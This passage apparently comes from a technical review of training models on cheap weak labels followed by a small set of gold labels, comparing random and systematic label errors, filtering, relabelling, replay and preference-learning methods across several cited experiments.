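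When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When the same false rule applied to every problem of a type, models of four sizes scored 43.5% to 48.8%, and close to 50% on problems where both solutions had the same length. The models had therefore partly filtered out the random errors but not the consistent ones.

The effect is smaller than suggested by the usual test, which compares the correct solution with only one wrong one. On that test, the 86-million-parameter model looked right 87.4% of the time, mostly because it had spread its remaining probability over many possible mistakes. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution under the stricter measure. One of the consistent errors was also an exception. It was a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem, and it left the correct solution with 55.6%. Krestnikov has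 no explanation for that result. Half of the solutions in these experiments were wrong, compared with 20% of the company's weak labels, so the experiments are better evidence of a difference between the two kinds of error than of its size.

### How long to train on gold labels, and what to replay

In the shrinkage example, the best length for the gold stage also depends on the kind of error in the weak labels. With 100 gold labels and a learning rate of 0.1, the best length is 27 steps if the weak labels have a bias of 0.2, 7 steps if the bias is 0.05, and 0 steps if there is no bias.

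When the model is a neural network, there is another reason to stop the gold stage early. At first, the gold examples that the model gets badly wrong produce the largest gradients, so a short stage mostly corrects mistakes. Once the model fits those examples, the remaining updates fit details of the gold set. Because all inputs share the same weights, these updates also change predictions for other inputs, and nothing in the gold data preserves what the model learned about those inputs in the weak stage. A long gold stage can therefore erase correct knowledge along with the weak labeller's mistakes. This loss of earlier knowledge is called catastrophic forgetting.

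Replay reduces forgetting by mixing data from the earlier stage into the later one. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve performance on the new task. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing some web text into the second stage lowered the loss on the new task. Without replay, the same improvement would have taken between 1.09 and 1.87 times as much task data. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%.

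These results don't carry over directly to weak labels. The replayed web text was not mislabelled, and it was not meant to teach the new task. Replay also stopped helping when three quarters of the task's data had already appeared in the first stage. The company's weak stage consists entirely of examples of the task, so it is closer to that case.

Replaying uncorrected weak labels also brings back their errors. As calculated earlier for mixing, systematic errors can then change the model's decisions, while random ones seldom do. The company could therefore replay its weak labels safely if their errors were random. If the errors were systematic, it would do better to replay corrected labels, as the Thai segmentation study did to protect patterns missing from its gold set. Alternatively, it could replay only the kinds of answer on which the small model and the expert agree, which would be the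 short answers in the long-answer example.

Mallen and Belrose reset the optimizer between stages, and Kotha and Liang also raise a question about whether that helps. In their work, training with a single learning-rate schedule and no reset matched standard fine-tuning on 2.8 to 9.9 times as much task data. They think the gain probably came from avoiding both the reset and a second warm-up of the learning rate. But their first stage contained no wrong labels, so a reset may still help when the earlier gradients reflect a labeller's mistakes.

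### Theory: why knowing where the errors lie helps

In the formula above, the best error is at least half of the smaller of $b^2$ and $v$, so shrinkage with a single weight can at most halve the error of the better of the two estimates it combines. Similarly, Bastani (2018) proved in *Predicting with Proxies* that, for linear regression with many features, averaging a model fitted to weak data with one fitted to gold data can improve on the better of the two by at most a constant factor, however well the developer chooses the weight. The same limit applies to mixing the two datasets with extra weight on the gold examples.

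Bastani escapes the limit by assuming that the weak data is misleading about only a few features. The first step fits coefficients $\hat\beta_{\text{weak}}$ to the weak data. The second fits the gold data with a penalty on every departure from them:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{m}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta-\hat\beta_{\text{weak}}\rVert_1$$

Here *X* contains the features of the gold examples, and *y* contains their labels. The penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in the coefficients, so it favours changing a few of them and leaving the rest unchanged.

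Suppose there are *d* features and the weak data is misleading about *s* of them. For a given accuracy, training on gold labels alone, averaging and weighted mixing all need a number of gold labels proportional to $d^2$. The two-step method needs a number proportional to $s^2(\log d)^2$. The proof assumes that outcomes are linear in the features, that weak data is plentiful and varied enough to determine every coefficient, and that the gold data is varied enough to reveal the *s* differences.

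The assumption seems to hold in one of Bastani's examples. The travel site Expedia has many records of clicks on hotels, which can serve as weak labels for the much rarer purchases. Models of clicks and purchases were nearly the same except in how they used price, because customers click on more expensive hotels than they are willing to book.

This method would also suit the company's long-answer problem if the small model's mistake were mainly a wrong coefficient on length. Random errors, by contrast, can make every coefficient wrong. In a linear model of the probability that an answer is accurate, flipping 20% of labels at random multiplies every feature's coefficient by 0.6, although the prediction still crosses 50% at the same place. Sequential training may therefore gain most from gold labels when the weak labeller's errors are systematic but simple. However, ordinary training on gold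 labels has no penalty that favours making only a few changes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning a network would be as efficient.

Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, analysed a version of the sequence closer to deep learning. A network learns features from *N* weak labels, and a second, usually smaller, model then uses those features to learn from *m* gold labels. If the error of the weak stage falls in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$ and *N* grows at least as fast as $m^{\beta}$, then the final model's excess error is of order

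$$\frac{\log m}{m} + \frac{1}{m^{\alpha\beta}}$$

Excess error is the difference in error between the final model and the best model that could be built on the best features for the weak task. In a typical case, α is 1/2. If the number of weak labels then grows with the square of the number of gold ones, the excess error falls roughly in proportion to $1/m$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{m}$. The company's 10,000 weak labels happen to equal the square of its 100 gold ones, but the theorem only describes rates of growth, so it can't be used to work out how many labels are enough.

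The theorem needs three main assumptions about the two sets of labels:

- Some set of features determines the weak label, or nearly does.
- Those features and the input together leave little doubt about the gold label.
- If two sets of features lead to the same weak prediction, replacing one with the other must not change the loss on gold labels.

The third assumption excludes the company's hardest case. A network could predict the small model's labels perfectly using features that don't distinguish accurate long answers from inaccurate ones, but the gold stage would need that distinction. A pretrained network may already represent the difference and keep it through the weak stage, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

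### When to switch to a better labeller

A developer may also be able to choose among several labellers with different prices and errors. Gupta and Li (2026), in *When is a better LLM worth paying for?*, analyse when to move from a cheap, biased source of data to a more expensive one during training. They divide training into stages, each of which halves the expected squared distance between the model's parameters and the best ones. If that distance is at most *R* at the start of a stage, a source is accurate enough when

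$$B \le \frac{\sqrt{3}}{72}\,\mu R$$

where *B* is the bias in the source's average gradient and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Among the sources that pass, the algorithm picks the one that can complete the stage at the lowest cost.

Random mistakes that cancel on average add variance to the gradients but no bias. A source with only such mistakes remains usable to the end, and the algorithm replaces it only when a more precise source becomes cheaper overall. A source with systematic errors has a fixed *B*, so it fails the test once the model gets close enough to the best parameters, and the developer then has to switch sources regardless of price.

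Gupta and Li assume that the loss is smooth with a single minimum, as in linear regression, and that each source's price and bias are known. They prove that when no source is biased, switching between sources never costs more than using the best single source throughout. With *K* stages, switching can be cheaper by a factor of up to about *K*/log *K*.

In their main experiment, language models filled in missing information about job candidates, and a linear regression used the completed data to predict scores on a programming test, so the errors were in the inputs, not the labels. With 10% of the values missing, the algorithm began with two prompts for GPT-5.4 Nano, moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, and finished with the average of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It reached its target for about $72, compared with $240 using that average throughout. With 40% missing, it cost about $11.50, compared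 with about $30 for the best single source, Claude Haiku 4.5. With 20% missing, switching cost about as much as the best single source.

Those savings depend on paying for a row of data every time training uses it, which Gupta and Li describe as an accounting device. A developer who bought each completed dataset once and reused it would pay about $5.75 for all four sources in the 10% experiment, but only $4.58 for the final one. The company can also store and reuse its labels, so it would have no financial reason to start with a worse set if it could afford enough of the better one.

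A second algorithm handles unknown biases by occasionally checking progress with a trusted gradient and permanently dropping any source that repeatedly fails the check. Frequent checks are expensive, but if they are too rare, money is wasted training on a source that has stopped helping. When each check cost $1, the best budget for training between checks was between $1.40 and $2.24. The checks resemble using gold validation labels to decide when to end the weak stage. However, the analysis assumes that the trusted gradient is exact, so it can't be used to estimate how many gold labels a reliable check would need, which is the company's main difficulty.

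### Experiments with different errors and the same gold labels

Some results from Hendrycks and colleagues separate the value of gold labels from the value of correction. The table shows the percentage test error, averaged over all noise levels, for uniform and flip noise on CIFAR-10 with 5% gold labels. Relabelling here means blending the weak labels with predictions from a network trained on the gold labels.

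| Method | Uniform noise | Flip noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gold alone | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| All labels, uncorrected | 31.9 | 53.3 |
| Relabelling | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Loss correction, matrix estimated without gold | 9.1 | 38.6 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 9.0 | 6.6 |

Correction helped a lot under uniform noise, but the gold labels added almost nothing to it. Under flip noise, the gold labels lowered the error by 32 points because they showed which classes were mislabelled as which. Relabelling had the same error under both kinds of noise and ranked between the other methods. However, both kinds of noise are class-conditional, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not test sequential training.

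Robinson and colleagues tested training on weak labels and then gold labels on CIFAR-10, using two sets of weak labels. One set came from a network with 90% accuracy, so its errors depended on the input, and the other had random errors at about the same rate. They measured how quickly the final error fell as they increased the number of gold labels, $m$, and grew the number of weak labels in proportion to $m^2$. The error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.97}$ with the network's labels and $m^{-0.81}$ with the random errors, compared with about $m^{-0.45}$ for gold labels alone. Four times as many gold labels would therefore divide the error by 3.8, 3.1 and 1.9 respectively.

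This result need not contradict the view that systematic errors do more harm. It suggests that errors a model can learn are less of a problem when a gold stage follows than when training ends with the weak labels. A network can learn to predict another network's labels, including the mistakes, and may acquire useful features in doing so. The gold stage then has to change only how the model uses those features. Random errors give the first stage nothing more to learn and make its gradients noisier. However, the exponents describe how fast the error falls, not how large it is, and the experiment did not include a correction method.

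de Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, tested how well forgetting alone can remove different kinds of error. They trained networks on mislabelled images, dropped every image whose label was wrong, and fine-tuned on the rest for ten passes. Every remaining label agreed with the one the network had already seen, so no example contradicted a mistake. Fine-tuning still raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.4% to 92.8% when the errors swapped similar classes, and from 87.5% to 91.7% when 40% of labels had errors that depended on the image. Retraining from scratch on the same correct labels gave 93.3% and 91.8%.

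Another method kept the mislabelled images but gave them random labels during fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, with 20% or 50% of labels wrong at random, it beat plain fine-tuning by about 1 point. When the errors depended on the image, it led by 1.3 to 3.7 points, although some of these averages varied by 2 or 3 points between runs. A likely reason is that dropping the mislabelled images removes most examples of the kinds of image that tend to be mislabelled, just as a perfect filter would remove all the company's long, inaccurate answers. Even a random label helps break the link between such an image and the wrong class.

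These experiments used far more trusted information than the company has. De Santana and Cordeiro knew which of the 50,000 training labels were wrong, and in the comparisons above they fine-tuned on tens of thousands of correct ones. With that many correct labels, forgetting removed most of the damage from each kind of error. The network would begin to memorise a hundred gold labels after much less training, so those labels would need to directly contradict the mistakes in the weak labels.

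The gold stage didn't help with one kind of error. In some tests, de Santana and Cordeiro replaced 30% of the CIFAR-10 images with pictures of other things and gave them arbitrary labels. The network's accuracy was 95.1% before fine-tuning on the correct labels and 93.3% after. Stray images may do little harm because they don't contradict the labels of the real ones. But the result needs checking, because the reported accuracy before fine-tuning was also 95.11% when 60% of the images were stray, even though that dataset should have contained 15,000 fewer real images.

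## Whether the results hold when weak models label data for strong ones

Most of the evidence so far comes from keyword rules, crowd workers or artificial noise, and from student models that knew little about the task before training. But a large language model trained on a smaller one's labels may already be able to do the task, and the smaller model's mistakes tend to be systematic because they come from gaps in knowledge or reasoning. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) suggests that methods built for randomly flipped labels may not work well on such mistakes.

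A student that already knows the task should need few gold labels, as Mallen and Belrose found with GPT-4o-mini. This favours training on gold labels alone or adding a short gold stage after the weak labels. A corruption matrix cannot correct systematic mistakes. But a weak language model, unlike a keyword rule, has internal activations, which may show that an answer is unreliable even when the model gives it confidently.

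### Filtering by the teacher's activations

Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a filter on this idea. The teacher first answers questions from a source dataset that has gold labels, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. A small network, the trust function, learns to predict that mark from the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer. The teacher then labels a target dataset, the trust function gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the student trains on the labels with the highest scores.

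They tested the filter on three kinds of task. For general knowledge, the source was MMLU and the targets were five other multiple-choice datasets. For mathematics, the trust function was trained on one set of problems and filtered answers to another. For chess, the source and target were separate sets of puzzles from the website Lichess. They trained students on mathematics with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the label, and used LoRA fine-tuning for the other tasks.

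The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the pairs. The unfiltered students trained on weak labels chosen without the filter, and the gold students trained on gold labels from the target dataset. Both groups trained on as many labels as the filtered students.

| Task | Teacher and its accuracy | Student | Before training | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gold | Recovery, unfiltered | Recovery, filtered |
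|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B, 43.1 | OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 48% | 99% |
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B, 43.1 | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 12% | 96% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B, 52.6 | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 87% | 101% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | Qwen3-1.7B, 4.3 | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 84% | 91% |
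| Mathematics (MATH) | Gemma3-1B, 43.5 | Llama3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 | −47% | About 90% |
| Chess | OLMo2-1B, 28.5 | OLMo2-13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 70% | 76% |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B, 6.9 | Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 95% | 110% |

Filtering helped in every row, and students trained on filtered labels often did about as well as those trained on gold labels. On general knowledge, the difference between the two was statistically significant for only three of the eight students, and for one of those three, filtered labels gave the better result. The gain from filtering varied a lot. It was small for Qwen students, because training on unfiltered labels had already closed most of the gap, and larger for Llama3.1-8B, which unfiltered labels made worse.

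The unfiltered baseline is also weaker than what a developer would do, because it used only as many weak labels as the filter kept. Without a filter, a developer would have no reason to throw away most of the weak labels.

### A possible leak in the general-knowledge results

On the general-knowledge datasets, with OLMo2-1B as the teacher, the trust function separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on both parts of ARC, a set of school science questions, and on OpenBookQA. The AUROC was only 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA. These scores need a closer look, because it would be surprising if a small network could detect a weak model's mistakes almost perfectly on some datasets and much less well on others.

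One explanation is that the trust function had already been trained on gold labels for many of the questions it later filtered. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but it comes with an auxiliary training file of about 100,000 more, drawn from datasets that include ARC and OpenBookQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a source set of about 100,000 labels, so they probably used that file.

OpenBookQA accounts for about four fifths of the filter's average gain with OLMo2-13B. On SciQ and SocialIQA, which the overlap should not affect, filtering still beat unfiltered training for all eight students, but only by 0.2 to 2.5 points. The concern does not apply to mathematics or chess, where the sources were different.

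### How many gold labels the filter used

In a separate chess test, the filter's AUROC was 0.76 with 100 gold labels, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. Even an AUROC of 0.76 could be useful. If the company's filter reached it, and the scores of right and wrong labels followed two normal curves of equal width, keeping the higher-scoring half of the 10,000 weak labels would raise their accuracy from 80% to about 92%. But filters only remove labels, so the company would still have no long answers marked "inaccurate".

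The developer must also decide how many labels to keep. On general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many labels as the teacher had got right, up to 2,000 per dataset, to give each method the same amount of data. Counting the correct labels requires gold labels for the target training set. For practical use, they propose scoring some target examples that have gold labels, then choosing the lowest threshold at which an upper bound on the error rate stays under a chosen limit.

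With 3,000 gold-labelled puzzles and a limit of 10%, this procedure kept 16% of the weak labels. A stricter version, which corrects for trying many thresholds, found no threshold that met the limit. The company could not use even the lenient version at that limit, because the bound would still be 10.7% if all 100 of its gold examples passed the threshold with no errors.

Gold labels from another dataset help only if the format is similar. A trust function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.556, barely better than guessing. A company could therefore reuse gold labels from an older chatbot project that used the same kind of yes-or-no judgement, but probably not from an unrelated task.

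### The baseline missing from *Trust Functions*

No experiment fine-tuned the student on the gold source labels that trained the trust function. The gold students in the table learned from gold target labels, which the method assumes the developer doesn't have, so their scores are an upper bound. A developer could instead fine-tune the student on the source labels alone, or train it on the weak target labels and then on the source labels. Either might have worked well, given that about 100,000 multiple-choice source labels were available.

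The chess experiment comes closest to providing the first of these baselines, because its source and target data are the same kind of puzzle. The students trained on gold labels used 50,000 puzzles, the same number that gave the best trust function in the separate test. If the main trust function used about as many, the comparison with gold alone is roughly fair. In that comparison, filtering did better than gold alone for four of the eight students, worse for three, and about the same for one.

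Where filtering improved results, most of the gain came from which puzzles it selected. Qwen3-14B scored 44.1% when trained on the filtered puzzles with the teacher's moves, and 43.6% when the researchers replaced those moves with gold ones. With gold labels on a random set of puzzles, it scored 39.9%. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but this did not fully explain the gain, since unfiltered labels on puzzles of matching difficulty scored only 35.9%. The researchers also used each student as the teacher for the next larger model, which raised the 14B model's score to 48.2%.

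### Asking whether the student already knows

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use gold labels to assess what the student knows instead of what the teacher knows. They have the student answer questions from ARC, mark the answers against gold labels, and train a classifier inside the student to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. On the target task, the student trains on its own answer when the classifier's score is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, smoothed slightly towards the labels of similar questions. This is a form of relabelling that replaces weak labels only on questions the student can probably answer.

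The next table gives accuracy for Qwen-14B with labels from Qwen-1.8B. The fourth row is a control in which the student learned the classifier alongside the task but never used it to choose labels.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Weak labels | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Smoothed weak labels, no classifier | 89.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| Weak labels, classifier trained but not used | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
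| Full method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Gold labels from the target task | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The full method gained about 2.5 points over plain weak training on each dataset. Just training the classifier gained 1.9, 1.7 and 0.9 points, so much of the benefit may come from letting the student learn from gold-derived labels at all. Fine-tuning the student directly on the ARC labels might have had a similar effect, but Lang and colleagues did not try it. The full method beat the best method that used no gold labels by only 1.0, 0.1 and 0.9 points.

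This classifier also transferred poorly to some tasks. After training on ARC, it had an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. Its AUROC was only 0.64 on a harder test of common sense and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, on school mathematics problems. The trusted data therefore has to come from a task fairly close to the target, as it did for the trust function.

### Preference labels

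Galatolo and Beloucif, who used a probe to turn 500 gold preference labels into a much larger dataset, also tested how the probe's advantage depends on the number of gold labels. They ran these tests with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

Training on the probe's labels worked better than training directly on the same 500 gold labels for four of five models. Qwen3-14B trained on the probe's labels won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%. Gemma 3 4B did almost equally well with either method, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did slightly better with the gold labels alone.

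The researchers then gave the gold-only model more labels while the probe kept its original 500. They put the point where gold-only training overtook relabelling between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. At 2,500, gold-only training was ahead for all five models, and for Gemma 3 4B it was already ahead at 1,000. Relabelling with 500 gold labels was therefore roughly equivalent to training directly on 1,000 to 2,500. A probe with 2,500 labels might do a little better, although the gains from more probe data had begun to level off at about 500.

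The training loss also affected the results. A Qwen3-0.6B model trained with ordinary DPO on the probe's labels won 17% of comparisons and lost 63% against one trained on all 50,000 original labels. With label smoothing, which assumes that every label has the same fixed chance of being wrong, it won 25% and lost 33%. Jiang and colleagues applied the same idea to shopping queries, but their loss varied the assumed chance of error by example.

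Results with another preference loss, IPO, are hard to interpret. On the main dataset, training on probe labels worked better than training on the 50,000 original labels for three of five models. On a second dataset, Nectar, it worked worse than training on random labels for all five, which makes IPO a poor test of label quality.

A strong student may also be able to do the labelling itself. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked Qwen3-14B which answer was better, it matched 90% of the labels on Nectar, while a probe on the 0.6B model's activations matched 75%. But on the main dataset, the large model did no better than chance. Gold labels seem to be most useful where the preferences differ from those a model has already learned.

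### Mixing human and synthetic preferences

Pooling did no better in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) than in the earlier experiments. The paper compared human preference pairs at $1.30 each with synthetic pairs at one or two cents each. The synthetic labels came from Qwen-3-32B, which is larger than the 7B and 8B models being trained, so the paper tests cheap labels rather than weak teachers.

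Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. Human data never overtook it on summarisation, and did so on helpfulness only at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, for two of three models.

With a budget of $13,000, the researchers also tried spending 95% to 99% on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two sources used alone. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarisation, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons with reference summaries, while human data alone won 59% and the best synthetic run won 72%. The mixtures still contained at least 9,500 human pairs, so adding thousands of synthetic ones seems to have made the human data less effective.

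Banerjee and colleagues mixed synthetic and human pairs in one training run instead of training on the synthetic pairs first. Their result is therefore further evidence against mixing but little evidence about sequential training. The human labels also may not be good enough to count as gold. Training on one popular human dataset, built from votes on Reddit comments, made every model worse.

In one of their results, Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of the summary comparisons before training and 20% after training on 230 human pairs. It took about 6,000 pairs to get back to where it started. A few hundred examples can apparently damage a strong model's ability before there are enough to improve it. Nobody has shown that the same happens after a weak stage, but a developer with 100 gold labels should compare the student's accuracy before and after the gold stage.

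### Repairing demonstrations instead of the model

Developers often train a language model on demonstrations of good answers and then on comparisons between its own answers. Ye and colleagues had a small model provide both, which made the supervision unreliable. The larger models trained on the demonstrations outperformed them, but further training with DPO on the small model's comparisons improved the larger models little and sometimes made them worse.

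Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations. They split the data in half and train a model on each half. Each model then writes new answers for the other half, since it may have memorised the mistakes in its own. The small model compares each new answer with the old one, and the preferred answer stays in the dataset, though at most 15% of answers are replaced per round. A fresh student then trains on the revised data.

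Refinement beat DPO in all four settings, which covered mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The students had up to 70 billion parameters. Refinement also did better in a study where people had only a minute or two to write each demonstration. The comparisons were essential, because performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations with new answers without checking which was better.

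Ye and colleagues' explanation for DPO's failure is also relevant to sequential training. When comparisons are unreliable, DPO needs a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model to avoid learning their mistakes. But the same penalty prevents the model from unlearning mistakes it picked up from the demonstrations. Retraining from scratch on better data avoids this problem. Fine-tuning on gold answers is less prone to it because reliable labels allow larger changes to the model, and DPO did improve the model when the comparisons were always right.

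Refinement improved the model more than DPO did with the same reliable comparisons. This is some evidence, from large language models with weak supervision, for correcting the data over continuing to train the model. However, the reliable comparisons came from checking answers against known solutions across the training set, which takes far more gold labels than the company has. In addition, the second stage used DPO instead of fine-tuning on gold answers.

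### The experiment that is still missing

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared sequential training with joint correction on the same strong language model, using a weaker model's labels and the same gold budget. The Thai segmentation study by Sirichotedumrong and colleagues has the right design because it combines each version of the weak labels with each kind of final stage, but its labeller is far larger than its student. Qu and colleagues tested reweighting on a 7-billion-parameter model, but without a gold fine-tuning stage.

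Joint methods for language models are still developing. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Training with ML-labeled Data via Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Optimization*, apply the additive correction to each training step and test it on tasks that include fine-tuning a language model. Let $g_t$ be the gradient from a batch of gold labels. Let $d_t$ be the gradient from a separate batch of weak labels, minus the gradient that the weak labels would give on the gold batch. The model follows

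$$g_t + \lambda_t d_t, \qquad \lambda_t = -\frac{\sum_{s<t} g_s \cdot d_s}{\sum_{s<t} \lVert d_s \rVert^2}$$

The method sets the weight λ to the value that would have minimized the total squared length of the combined gradients over all earlier steps. Using only earlier steps keeps the estimate unbiased, and the developer does not have to tune the weight. The analysis compares the method with training on gold labels alone and assumes that each batch is a fresh random draw. A set of 100 gold examples would repeat every few steps, violating that assumption, so the company could not rely on the theory.

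A suitable experiment would use a strong pretrained student and a much weaker teacher, on a task with known answers that the student can't already do from a prompt. The gold budgets could be 20, 100, 500 and 2,500 labels, including those used for validation. At each budget, the researchers would train one student on the uncorrected weak labels, one on filtered labels, one on relabelled data, and one on the weak labels with an additive loss. They would measure each student with and without a gold stage that reuses that budget's gold labels. The baselines would be training on gold labels alone, training on a mix of weak and gold labels, and prompting the student with gold examples.

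The errors should vary as well. One set of weak labels would come directly from the teacher, and another would have the same error rate but with the mistakes scattered at random. Comparing the two would show how much the results depend on the errors being systematic. Test scores should be reported separately for the kinds of input the teacher gets wrong, because an average could hide a method's failure to correct those mistakes.

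Each comparison would need many different gold samples. If the gap between two methods had a standard deviation of 2 points across samples, it would take about 16 samples to measure a 1-point gap with a standard error of half a point. That is practical for the uncorrected sequence, because every gold sample can start from the same weak-stage model. The corrected versions take more compute, because each new gold sample changes the weak labels or the loss and requires a new weak stage.
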